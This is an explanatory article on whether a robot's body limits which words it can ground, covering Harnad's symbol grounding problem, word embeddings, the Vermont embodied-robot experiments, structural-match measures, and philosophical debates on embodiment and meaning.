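# Symbol grounding in embodied AI: does a body's sensorimotor structure determine which words it can understand?

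## The symbol grounding problem for a machine with a body

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a word or other symbol comes to mean something to the system that uses it, not only to the people who read that system's output. It began as a criticism of computer models of the mind, but it is also a practical problem in robotics. A robot that receives the word "push" has to turn it into a movement of its own joints, and robots differ in which joints they have. Some roboticists have therefore asked whether a robot's morphology, the physical design of its parts, joints, motors and sensors, limits the words it can come to understand. In experiments between 2016 and 2020, a group at the University of Vermont made the clearest case that it does, building on an older argument about dictionaries.

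### The dictionary and the merry-go-round

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which argued against a theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, much as a computer program does. A symbol here is a token with an arbitrary shape, such as a scratch on paper or a state inside a machine. The rules determine which tokens may follow which, based only on their shapes. A person can read the results as statements about horses or the weather, but that interpretation comes from the person, just as the words in a book mean something only because readers already know the language.

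Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry defines unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so following the definitions never leads to a meaning. Harnad thought this task was difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and ordinary experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for a learner with no first language, whose situation resembles that of a purely symbolic program. Even the whole of Chinese literature would not help this learner.

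*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the same point using graph theory, treating a dictionary as a network in which words link to the words they help define. Because definitions run in circles, nobody can learn the entire dictionary from definitions alone. But a reader who learns a much smaller "grounding set" of words some other way can learn all the others through their definitions. Humans learn the grounding set through inborn categories or sensorimotor experience. Only some words therefore need a direct link to the world, since the rest can be learned from them.

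Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that the symbols could be connected to cameras and other devices "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. To connect the symbol "horse" to horses, a machine must be able to distinguish horses, in any pose or light, from mules, donkeys and everything else.

### Harnad's remedy: building names from the senses up

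Harnad's remedy starts from two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is judging whether two things are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identification is giving a thing its category name. A person can tell two animals apart without knowing what either is, so Harnad gave each ability its own kind of internal representation.

An iconic representation is an analogue copy of the pattern an object projects onto the sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. Superimposing two of these copies and registering the mismatch is enough to discriminate between them. It is not enough to identify a horse, because there are endlessly many horse images and they blend continuously into images of other animals.

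A categorical representation is a filtered version of those images that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things one might confuse with them. Evolution may have supplied some of the filters, but Harnad thought most were learned. He proposed that the learning mechanism was a neural network, a program that receives images with their correct names and uses this feedback to adjust the strengths of its internal connections until it names the images correctly.

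The system then attaches a name to the category. At this stage "horse" is only a sound or mark that the system reliably produces when horses are present, and Harnad denied that it means anything yet, any more than a camera's image means the thing in front of the lens. Names gain meaning when the system combines them into descriptions. Suppose it has learned "horse" and "stripes" from its own sensory experience. If someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra on first sight. "Zebra" is then linked to the world through the two older words, and the system could learn most of a language in the same way. The basic words need not include "horse", as long as some set of words has a direct sensory link.

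Harnad held that the only workable approach is to build symbols up from the senses, and he later objected to attaching a finished vocabulary to sensors.

Harnad's *On the Virtues of Theft Over Honest Toil* (1996) added an account of what makes a category correct. It contrasts two ways of acquiring a category. A forager can learn to tell mushrooms from toadstools by "honest toil", eating them and sometimes falling ill. Or the forager can learn by "theft", when somebody says that toadstools are the white ones with red spots. Theft is quicker and safer, but it works only for a listener who already has the categories "white", "red" and "spots", so "it cannot be linguistic theft all the way down". In toil, the consequences of a wrong guess, such as falling ill, correct the forager.

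### What a body adds

In his 1990 paper, Harnad explained symbol grounding with the example of recognizing a horse by sight. He set motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming that what held for sensing would also hold for movement. A camera and a neural network could ground much of the meaning of "horse" and "stripes", but they would do worse with "push" or "heavy".

In *Grounding words in perception and action* (2005), Deb Roy, who built talking robots at the MIT Media Laboratory, reviewed the early attempts to fill this gap. According to Roy, systems that linked words only to visual categories could not in principle tell "round" from "ball". Both words go with the same shapes, but a ball is also something one can grasp, roll and throw. Verbs raise a similar difficulty. One program that Roy discusses, by David Bailey and colleagues, represented verbs as control routines for a simulated arm.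 "Pick up" and "put down" had routines with different structures, while "push" and "shove" shared a single routine and differed only in settings such as force and speed.

Roy's robot, Ripley, was an arm with a camera that could respond to requests such as "hand me the blue one on your right". Its software kept a three-dimensional model of the table, the person it was talking to and the robot's own body. The model represented each object as a set of predictions, such as that a coloured region will appear if the camera turns to a certain spot, or that the gripper will touch something if it closes there. When a prediction failed, the software revised the model. Roy defined words using the same predictions. He tied "red" to what the camera should register after the robot moves to look at something, and "heavy" to what the arm should register while lifting. "Ball" combined the expected roundness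 with all the actions that could move the object.

A body has motors as well as sensors, and each use of the motors changes what the sensors register next, which gives the system a way to find out that it was wrong. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, makes the same loop central to human meaning. It holds that people's words rest on direct causal contact with things and on practical engagement with their affordances, the actions that things make possible. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), as its title indicates, denies that a body is needed for any of this.

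If "heavy" is the feel a robot expects when lifting, as in Roy's scheme, then a robot with strong motors and a robot with weak ones will attach different expectations to the word, and a robot that cannot lift will have no such expectation. Roy did not pursue this consequence. Each body has its own sensorimotor structure, the pattern of similarities and differences among the movements it can make and the sensations they produce. Two movements that produce nearly the same sensations in a machine on wheels may produce quite different ones in a machine on legs.

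### Words as lists of numbers

Language has a structure too, and computers represent it with word embeddings. An embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts receive similar vectors. The idea comes from linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that near-synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear alongside the same words in sentences.

The simplest way to make such a list is to count neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give counts from Wikipedia for how often certain words turn up close to four others. Three of their columns are enough to show the method:

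| | near "computer" | near "data" | near "pie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |

Each row is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow pointing from the origin into a three-dimensional space. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lectures, gives the formula:

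cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The numerator is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For "digital" and "information", the numerator is 1,670 × 3,325 + 1,683 × 3,982 + 5 × 5, or 12,254,481. The lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, and their product is about 12.3 million, so the cosine is 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. The cosine for "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, which means their arrows are nearly at right angles. Semantic distance is usually one minus the cosine, so the first pair is 0.004 apart and the second 0.982.

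Dividing by the lengths keeps common words from looking similar to everything just because their counts are large. "Strawberry" has far lower counts than "cherry", but the cosine between them is above 0.999 because both arrows point almost straight along the "pie" axis. Using three hand-picked columns exaggerates these contrasts. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands. Methods such as word2vec learn a list of only a few hundred numbers for each word, which serves the same purpose.

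The learner still has only words related to other words, as in a dictionary. The entry 442 in the row for "cherry" records a relation to the word "pie", the row for "pie" would record relations to further words, and no number in the table comes from a cherry. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the vector grounding problem. Symbolic programs were stuck on a merry-go-round of symbols, and language models, which compute over vectors learned from text, seem to be stuck on "a carousel of numbers", as they put it in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They go on to argue that some of these models can escape it.

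One real difference from the dictionary is that a word's vector, unlike its shape, is not arbitrary. The vector for "cherry" reflects patterns of use, which partly follow the way the world is arranged. Whether that already amounts to meaning is in dispute, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) surveys the positions. For a robot, the more immediate difficulty is that words with similar vectors can call for different actions. "Left" and "right" appear in much the same sentences, so an embedding tends to put them near each other, but a robot that treats them as nearly equivalent will make wrong turns.

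### Three things that studies call "understanding"

Suppose a robot receives the vector for "jump" and leaves the ground. Whether it has understood the word depends on the criterion for understanding, and robot studies have used different criteria.

One test of understanding is obedience, meaning that the robot does what the word calls for. Experimenters can measure this directly by recording how far the body moved or by asking onlookers. A harder version uses a held-out word, one absent from the robot's training. If a robot that learned "jump" also responds properly to "leap", the programmers cannot have simply stored the answer for "leap".

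Another is predicting whether someone watching will say that the robot obeyed. A robot can predict this well and still obey poorly. For example, a robot on wheels may never manage to jump and yet correctly predict that observers will reject every attempt. A robot can also obey with no model of anybody's opinion, if a programmer has wired a fixed movement to each command.

Grasping meaning is harder to define. Harnad's 1990 standard was essentially behavioural. A system with proper symbols that could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to would have meanings of its own, though he added that this was "no guarantee" of meaning as a subject experiences it. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) distinguishes more sharply between the doing side of understanding and the felt side, since it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat. Measuring a robot's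 movements cannot establish whether the felt side is present.

Experiments can study a middle ground between obedience and feeling. In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) treat grounding as a matter of degree and distinguish a system that behaves as if it understands from one that has earned its meanings. To have earned them, the system must contain a mechanism that it acquired, through its own learning or evolution, because that mechanism brought success. The mechanism must also still contribute to success, which can be tested by switching it off. The probability of success with the mechanism running, minus the probability without it, should be clearly above zero when averaged over the test situations. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a lookup table can be accurate and because small changes of wording disrupt many systems that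 score well. *Lexical Consensus* (2026), a study of word learning in artificial agents, measures how well words fit the structure of the agents' perception and describes the result as a first layer of grounding, well short of the full problem.

Most robot experiments measure how well a robot follows instructions and predicts judgements. Any conclusion about meaning is an inference from those scores, and its strength depends on how well the experiment rules out simpler explanations, such as a stored answer.

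An experimenter can test whether a robot's body determines which words it can ground by keeping the representation of language fixed. The experimenter takes one embedding, learned from text before any robot was involved, gives the same vectors to machines with different bodies, and trains them all in the same way. Any difference in which words they master must then come from their bodies or from random variation between training runs.

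## The claim that a body must match the structure of language

An experiment of this kind needs a precise claim to test. The Vermont group built its argument over several papers, and the clearest short version comes from Matthews and Bongard, in *Crowd grounding* (2020). They wanted a robot to act similarly when it receives "jump" or "hop", and differently when it receives "crouch" or "launch". Their argument has four steps:

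1. Words that people use in similar ways lie close together in a word embedding.
2. A robot that acts similarly on similar words will obey a word it has never received before, as long as it already obeys a close neighbour of that word.
3. Whether a robot can act similarly on similar words depends partly on its body.
4. So a robot's body affects which words it can ground.

Step 2 gives the claim its practical appeal, because nobody can train a robot on every word people might use. In *Word2vec to behavior*, Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues (2019) described the goal as mapping the robot's learned sensorimotor structure onto the semantic structure of language. They tested step 3 by training six simulated robots with different bodies on the same few commands.

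A weakness of step 1 is that opposites such as "left" and "right" also get similar vectors. Matthews and colleagues used word2vec vectors and listed the cosine similarities among six commands. "Forward" and "backward" scored 0.42, while the near-synonyms "stop" and "suspend" scored only 0.38. If "forward" were the held-out word, the nearest word the robot knew would be "backward".

Training can partly correct this. A word2vec vector has 300 numbers, and Matthews and Bongard point out that their small neural networks can retain only a fraction of that information, so training may favour robots that keep the useful part. A network could then respond only to the numbers on which "forward" and "backward" differ. But it would need training on both words, or on others like them, to learn which numbers those are.

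### Three claims of different strength

The word "affects" in step 4 could mean several things. One reading is the capacity claim, that a body cannot carry out words for actions it is unable to perform. A robot bolted to a table cannot walk, whatever vector it receives. This claim is close to a truism, and the only evidence against it would be a body performing an action it was thought unable to perform. Such cases are plausible because many action words name a result without specifying the movement. Matthews and Bongard mention a robot that grasps with an electromagnet. Whether a robot without fingers lacks the capacity to grasp depends on what counts as grasping.

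The learnability claim is that a body's design affects how easily a robot learns to map words to behaviour. A test has to compare bodies that can all perform the commanded actions, because otherwise a difference in results may only reflect what each body can physically do. The claim gains support if such bodies, trained identically, differ reliably in how well they handle held-out words. It loses support if they do equally well, or if the gap closes with longer training or larger neural networks.

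Matthews and Bongard offer an intuition, which they did not test, about why bodies might differ in this way. A very simple body may not produce enough different behaviours to reflect the differences among words. A complex body may exaggerate small differences, so that two similar commands start similar movements that soon diverge. The problem with simple bodies is one of capacity, and only the problem with complex bodies concerns learning.

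The meaning claim, that a body's design fixes what a word can mean to the system that has it, is much stronger than the capacity claim. It implies that a wheeled robot and a legged robot attach different meanings to "go" even when both go where they should. Movement scores could establish this only if meaning something by a word were nothing more than moving correctly, and then the meaning claim would be the same as the capacity claim. Testing it requires other signs of understanding, such as describing the action, drawing inferences about it and noticing when somebody misuses the word. If someone who had never been able to walk did all of this with "walk" as well as walkers do, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A defender could reply that the meanings still differ in what Harnad calls the felt side of understanding, but then no experiment could count against the claim.

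### Measuring the match

All three claims are easier to examine with a number for structural match, the agreement between semantic and behavioural distances. To compute one, Matthews and Bongard took every pair of words, which for n words makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and recorded each pair's semantic distance and its behavioural distance, meaning how differently the robot acts on the two words. They then checked whether the pairs with large semantic distances also had large behavioural distances.

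The check is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance by its position when the column is sorted from smallest to largest. With m pairs and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The result is +1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Using ranks avoids having to compare metres with cosines. Neuroscientists and AI researchers use the same procedure to compare brain recordings with models, under the name representational similarity analysis, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*.

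An invented example with three words and three bodies shows how the measure works. Suppose the semantic distances are 0.2 for walk–stroll, 0.8 for walk–stop and 0.7 for stroll–stop. The behavioural distance between two words is the difference in how far a body travels on each. Body A travels 10 metres on "walk", 9 on "stroll" and 0 on "stop". Body B, a ball that keeps rolling, travels 10, 4 and 8 metres, and Body C travels 0, 1 and 10. The table gives each distance with its rank in brackets.

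| Word pair | Semantic distance | Body A | Body B | Body C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk–stroll | 0.2 (1) | 1 m (1) | 6 m (3) | 1 m (1) |
| stroll–stop | 0.7 (2) | 9 m (2) | 4 m (2) | 9 m (2) |
| walk–stop | 0.8 (3) | 10 m (3) | 2 m (1) | 10 m (3) |
| Rank correlation | | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The rank differences for Body A are all zero, so ρ = 1. The differences for Body B are −2, 0 and 2, whose squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. The ball cannot brake, so "stop" gives nearly the same result as "walk".

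The score is weak evidence because three pairs have only six possible orders, and a robot that moved at random would produce the right one about one time in six. The score also ignores the size of the differences. A body that travelled 10, 9.9 and 9 metres would score +1, even though it went nine metres after "stop". A body that never moved would have no score, because its distances would all be zero and could not be ranked.

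Choosing a measure of behavioural distance is harder than doing the arithmetic. Distance travelled suits "walk" and "stop" but not "clap". Comparing a robot's sensor recordings requires choosing which sensors to use. Matthews and Bongard considered that choice too subjective, so they estimated behavioural distance from the judgements of people watching the robots.

### A perfect score with every word wrong

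Body C stands still on "walk", barely moves on "stroll" and runs ten metres on "stop". It moves wrongly for every word but still scores +1, because each of its distances is ten metres minus Body A's distance for the same word, so the gaps between its distances are the same as Body A's. No statistic that uses only those gaps could tell the two bodies apart.

Structure alone therefore does not determine reference, the link between a word and the particular thing it stands for. The distances constrain how the movements relate to one another but do not determine which end of the scale is walking. Sceptics make the same argument about language models, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) lays it out.

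The mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical version of the problem in a reply to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that people never perceive the causes of their sensations directly and can infer only the structure of those causes. Someone who hears notes of different pitch can infer that the physical stimuli form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what the stimuli are in themselves.

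Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, began by defining structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if one draws a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

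A collection has a structure only with regard to some relation among its members, and in logic any list of pairs counts as a relation. Newman objected that we can therefore always find a relation that gives a collection of things any structure we like, "provided there are the right number of them". If we know only that the world has a certain structure under some relation, we know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

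Newman argued that refusing to count arbitrary lists of pairs as real relations would not rescue Russell's view. He took four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links a to each of the other three but none of those three to each other. Listing the pairs would produce this structure, but so does a genuine relation, that of having names from different alphabets. That relation is trivial, so Russell's defender would have to insist that only important relations count. Newman saw no way to judge which relations are important when one knows only which objects they connect. He concluded that Russell had to admit that we know at least one relation directly, such as two events happening close together in space and time.

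Robot experimenters are in a better position than Russell's observer because they choose the relation themselves. Once they choose metres travelled, a match is no longer automatic, and Body B fails. But the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a robot obeys perfectly, moving ten metres ahead on "forward", ten metres back on "backward" and staying put on "stop". The word2vec similarities listed by Matthews and colleagues give semantic distances of 0.58 for forward–backward, 0.83 for backward–stop and 0.87 for forward–stop. If behavioural distance is the distance between the robot's final positions, "forward" and "backward" are the furthest apart and the correlation is −0.87. If it is the difference in metres travelled, "forward" and "backward" are identical and the correlation is +0.87. Because the same behaviour can get either score, experimenters have to choose the measure before seeing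 the results.

Body C remains a problem even after that choice, because two opposite ways of assigning movements to words fit equally well with the relation everyone agrees on.

### Anchored words and rewards

The usual reply is to anchor a few words directly. Suppose a programmer makes the robot stand still on "stop", and the gaps between its movements must stay as they are in Body A. Then "walk" must be ten metres and "stroll" nine, as in Body A, because a robot cannot travel less than zero metres. One anchor is enough here because "stop" is at the end of the scale. Anchoring "stroll" at nine metres would leave two solutions, one with "walk" at 10 and "stop" at 0, and the other with "walk" at 8 and "stop" at 18. A second anchor would rule one of them out. If movements vary in two independent ways, like positions on a floor, the robot needs three anchors that do not lie on one line. In general,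 the number needed is one more than the number of dimensions. A robot whose movements vary in dozens of independent ways would need dozens of anchors if exact distances were its only other information.

A reward signal has the same effect. If the robot gets more reward for covering ground on "walk" and for keeping still on "stop", Body C gets the lowest possible score, and training will move it away from that behaviour. The 2019 experiment rewarded the robots for carrying out each training command, so no robot had to learn the meanings from structure alone. Structure mattered when a robot received a held-out word.

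Newman had already concluded that structure must be supplemented by something outside it, and psychologists reached a similar view with a computer model. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) asked how to tell whether two people, Joan and John, share a concept such as "mushroom" when everything else they know differs. Their program takes the distances among Joan's concepts and among John's, and looks for the pairing of concepts that makes the two sets of distances agree best. It can also use outside information, such as a label that both people use, which the experimenter can weight. They found that the distances and the outside information strengthened each other. They added that matching Joan's concept with John's does not reveal what either concept refers to in the world.

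Philosophers often reply by requiring that the system use the correspondence. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues, citing Newman, that structural correspondences are easy to find, and that one can give a system's internal states content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success. One of his examples is the rat's brain, where some cells fire when the animal is in a particular place and the cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. On several models of route planning, the rat uses this inner map to find a short way to its goal, so a map that resembled the surroundings less would lead to worse routes. Body C fails Williams's condition because it has no success to explain.

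Researchers could test the condition in a robot by scrambling the embedding, retraining the robot and checking whether it still obeys held-out words. If it does, its success did not depend on the structure of the embedding.

A reward connects words to outcomes directly, but a text embedding already has an indirect connection to the world. Ramidi and Scharp argue that patterns among words match patterns among things because people experienced the things and then wrote about them, and that this causal history is part of what gives words their meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a similar middle position, in which relations among words cannot replace reference but a machine may acquire reference through them. Robots still need anchors on either account, because the history that connects "walk" to walking does not specify which motors a particular machine should run.

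### How large and how irregular the structure must be

The number of anchors a robot needs depends on how well structure alone can match words to things. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, studied this with concepts that occur in both text and photographs. They built one embedding from each source and tested whether the distances within each embedding were enough to match each word to its kind of picture. For n concepts there are n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) possible one-to-one mappings, or 3,628,800 for ten concepts, and only one is correct.

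They sampled mappings of every degree of accuracy, scored each with the rank correlation described above, and checked whether more accurate mappings got higher scores. With ten concepts the relationship was very weak, at 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Each added concept provides another distance by which to identify each of the others.

In small sets, Roads and Love often found misleading mappings, which are wrong but score higher than the right one. Body C is an example. Suppose a robot can travel only 0, 1 or 10 metres. The obedient choice is 0 for "stop", 1 for "stroll" and 10 for "walk", with a rank correlation of 0.5. Body C's disobedient choice scores 1, so a learner that maximised structural match would always pick the disobedient choice.

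Size helps only if the two structures agree closely to begin with. Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane, made a copy with slight errors and had their program match the copied points to the originals without any outside information. With errors of about 0.3 per cent of the plane's width, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74 per cent with five and 92 per cent with fifteen. With errors of 0.6 per cent, the figure for fifteen points fell to 17 per cent. That is still far better than blind guessing, which would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts, but it is too unreliable to run a robot. The distances between a robot's movements are unlikely to match those in an embedding nearly as closely as these copies matched their originals.

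The structure must also be irregular. Roads and Love note that two concepts on their own cannot be told apart, and neither can any number of concepts that are all equally similar. Many robots have a related problem because they are symmetrical. If a machine moves equally well in both directions, swapping its responses to "forward" and "backward" changes none of the distances between its movements. Telling the two words apart requires anchoring one of them or giving the body a distinct front. Anchoring "stop" would not help, because it is equally far from both.

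Ramidi and Scharp report a study by Aho and colleagues that used real data. A simulated learner received some anchors, or known links between words and images, and then had to match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 anchors and about 90 per cent with 83, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A couple of dozen anchors therefore help a good deal but don't make the learner reliable. The words were mostly for objects, and commands may behave differently. The 2019 robot experiment used six commands, far too few for structure alone to identify words, so the rewards must have supplied most of the connection between words and movements.

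### Grounding as a structure-preserving map

Besides distances, the structure of language includes rules for combining words, and some researchers have modelled grounding as a map that preserves those combinations. In *Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms*, Lian, Goertzel and colleagues (2017) used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps, or morphisms, between them. They proposed one morphism from the grammar of a sentence to a logical formula, and others from logic to perception and action, so that understanding an instruction means following the chain of maps from the sentence to the body. They name Joseph Goguen's 2005 work as their closest predecessor, but they wanted a model of robots they were programming.

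They describe a body's possible movements with what they call an action grammar. Every position a robot can take is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a movement is a path through that space. Recurring movements, such as a reach or a walking gait, act like word classes in a sentence, and rules govern how they combine. For example, drawing the lower leg back often comes just before kicking it forward. The capacity claim can then be stated precisely in terms of the map from English to a robot's action grammar. A robot without knees would have a different action grammar, so the map would have to be different too, or for some instructions might not exist.

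But a map that preserves structure is not necessarily the correct one. In a symmetrical robot, the map that exchanges forward and backward preserves structure as well as the correct map does. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) argues more generally that category theory relates structures without specifying what they should be, and that similarity, grounding and learning all need further assumptions before anyone can compute with them.

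## Philosophical arguments about bodies and meaning

The meaning claim, that the design of a system's body fixes what a word can mean to that system, is older than the Vermont robots. Linguists and philosophers have argued since at least 1980 that human concepts depend on human bodies. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro calls the general idea conceptualization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes it as the view that the properties of an organism's body limit the concepts it can acquire, so organisms with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently.

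That definition makes two claims, that a body limits which concepts are possible and that different bodies produce different concepts. One could be true without the other, since a body might rule out a few concepts and leave the rest the same as in any other body. Conceptualization is a claim about concepts, so it applies to words only if a word's meaning to a system is the concept the system attaches to it.

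### Up, down, front and back

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave an early and influential argument for conceptualization in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They begin with the idea that people can learn unfamiliar concepts by comparing them with familiar ones. An adult explaining elections to a child may compare them to a foot race, in which the candidates are runners who can start too fast or trip each other up. English speakers similarly talk about love as a journey, with wrong turns and shared paths. But people cannot learn every concept this way, because they would have no concepts to start from.

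Harnad stopped the same regress in his dictionary example by linking some words directly to the senses. Lakoff and Johnson stopped it with the experience of moving a human body. They argued that "up" is a basic concept because almost every movement of an upright body changes its up-down orientation, maintains it or takes it into account. In their view, people build other concepts on the basic ones by metaphor, such as describing happiness as up, so the body shapes the whole system of concepts.

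In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), Lakoff and Johnson argue that the concepts "front" and "back" make sense only for beings that have fronts and backs. People see from the front, usually move in that direction, and deal with objects and other people on that side. They then project fronts onto objects. The front of a television is the side people face when they use it, and the front of a car is the end that faces the way it normally moves. Lakoff and Johnson say that stationary spheres, floating in some medium and perceiving equally in every direction, would not have these concepts.

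The thought experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that on a planet of spheres nobody would need the word "front" or be able to teach it. A single sphere living among people could learn from watching traffic that a car's front is the end that normally leads. Lakoff and Johnson explain a car's front the same way, without mentioning the observer's shape. Similarly, anchoring one word lets a symmetrical robot tell "forward" from "backward". The encyclopedia calls the claim about spheres speculative, since there are none to test. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, still counts Lakoff and Johnson's account as evidence about what any general intelligence needs, but concedes that humans are the only example available.

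Lakoff and Johnson's examples also show that the body does not fully determine what words mean. English speakers treat the side of a tree that faces them as its front, while speakers of Hausa, a West African language, treat the far side as the front, even though both have the same kind of body. People may give trees fronts because their own bodies have them, but that does not determine which side they call the front. A robot of any shape would have to learn that from the speakers around it.

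The step from basic concepts to abstract ones is just as open to question. Andy Clark's *Pressing the Flesh* (2008) quotes Shapiro's version of this step, in which organisms without bodies like ours would use other metaphors for happiness and sadness, and so give them different meanings. The encyclopedia blocks this inference by distinguishing concepts from conceptions. The concept of a bachelor is that of an unmarried man, but most people also have a *conception* of bachelors, perhaps as young or as womanisers, which is not part of the meaning. A creature that thought of happiness as warmth rather than height would have a different conception of it, but if it called the same people happy for the same reasons, it is hard to see why its concept would differ. Lakoff and Johnson can reply that a concept consists of the inferences it supports, and that a different metaphor supports different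 ones. The dispute then depends on which inferences are part of a word's meaning, and facts about bodies don't settle that question.

Psychologists have looked for direct evidence that the body shapes how people understand words. When people read "kick", brain areas that control kicking become active, and magnetic stimulation of such areas can affect how well people understand the word. Edmiston and Lupyan found that visual interference made people worse at answering whether a swan has a beak, but not whether a swan lays eggs. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza reply that the activity may simply spread from a word's meaning to things associated with it. On this account, thinking of a kick makes people think of moving a leg, which activates the motor areas. The stimulation results fit that reply less easily, because there the motor areas influence understanding. But these experiments did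 not compare different kinds of body, so while they can show that people use their motor systems to understand "kick", they cannot rule out that a system without legs could understand it some other way.

### Seeing red and seeing a straight line

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, uses colour as its main illustration of enaction, the view that an organism's physiology, movements and surroundings together produce the world it experiences. The book rejects the idea that the world comes with ready-made features for a mind to represent. According to an older version of the encyclopedia article *Embodied Cognition* (2011), one implication of enaction is that some cognitive capacities require certain bodily features, such as eyes, hands and legs.

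Lakoff and Johnson take the same view of colour and explain the biology. A banana reflects a fixed proportion of each wavelength, but the light reaching the eye changes between daylight and a light bulb. The banana still looks much the same yellow because the brain compensates. Surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same red. The eye's three kinds of colour-sensitive cells and the circuits behind them make some reds seem central and others marginal, and make red seem opposed to green. So nobody can say exactly what "red" covers without mentioning human bodies.

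This does not show that one needs such a body to mean red by "red". Clark points out that the concept of a chair reflects the shapes that suit human sitting, but he thinks little follows from this. A snake-shaped robot could still learn which objects people sit on. It could also learn which surfaces people call red, as long as its sensors detected enough differences. If its camera detects finer differences than the human eye does, the robot can learn to ignore the extra ones. But if two surfaces produce identical readings in its camera under every light, training on those readings cannot teach it that people call one red and the other brown. Adding a sensor that distinguishes the surfaces would remove this limit, which is the kind the capacity claim describes.

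People's eyes do not determine their colour vocabulary. Nunes and Antunes (2024) note in *Machines of Meaning* that people with ordinary vision can distinguish millions of colours, yet most English speakers get by with eleven colour words. Tsimane, a language of the Bolivian Amazon, has only three that everyone knows, for black, white and red. The number of colour words varies with what a community needs to talk about.

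Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë (2001) tied perception to the body more closely, holding that seeing consists of implicit knowledge of *sensorimotor contingencies*, the ways sensations change as one moves. Clark retells their example of looking at the middle of a long horizontal line. If the eye turns upward, the line's image on the curved retina bends. If the eye moves along the line, the image stays the same, because each stretch of a straight line is like every other. O'Regan and Noë proposed that seeing the line as straight and horizontal consists of knowing both patterns. In a later book, Noë concluded, "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours."

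The two patterns depend on the body to very different degrees. O'Regan and Noë observe that the unchanging image would hold for an eye of any shape, but the bending depends on the eye's shape. An ideal camera with a flat sensor keeps straight lines straight however it turns, so a robot with one would never encounter the bending. It would still have the unchanging image, which reflects straightness itself, and could use that to learn the word "straight". Clark suspects that O'Regan and Noë have described how human brains pick up information about straight lines, which another system could pick up differently. O'Regan and Noë's theory is also about conscious seeing, so extending it to words requires the further claim that the experience of straightness is part of what "straight" means.

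Clark does accept a closer link between action and the conscious experience of space. He asks readers to imagine creatures who see the world upside down but always move successfully, climbing mountains and planning routes without ever being surprised. It is hard to make sense of the idea that the world still looks upside down to them. The philosopher Pete Mandik argues that it is similarly hard to make sense of someone hearing a sound from a particular direction while having no idea how to turn or point towards it. If they are right, hearing a sound as coming from the left involves being disposed to act leftward in some way. Their argument would extend to the word "left" only if that experience is part of what the word means. A paralysed person can keep the disposition without being able to act on it. The disposition does not require a human shape either, since turning wheels, an arm or a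 camera to the left would all count.

### What the rest of the system can make up for

Clark's broader objection is that the body is one part of a larger system, and that other parts can make up for a difference in it. He describes an accountant, Ada, who works through columns of figures by jotting intermediate results on paper and looking back at them. Adder, a snake-like creature lying on a touch screen, carries out the same procedure by wriggling to produce symbols that it can read by touch. Odder does in its head some of the steps that Ada and Adder do on paper or on the screen. Clark argues that, as accountants, all three may be in the same mental states, because their systems go through the same overall sequence of steps.

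Shapiro argued that human vision needs a human body, partly because people move their heads to judge distance and these movements are part of the process of seeing. Clark accepts that bodily movements can be part of a mental process, but argues that a different body could support the same process, since a being with different eyes and a different brain could divide up the work differently.

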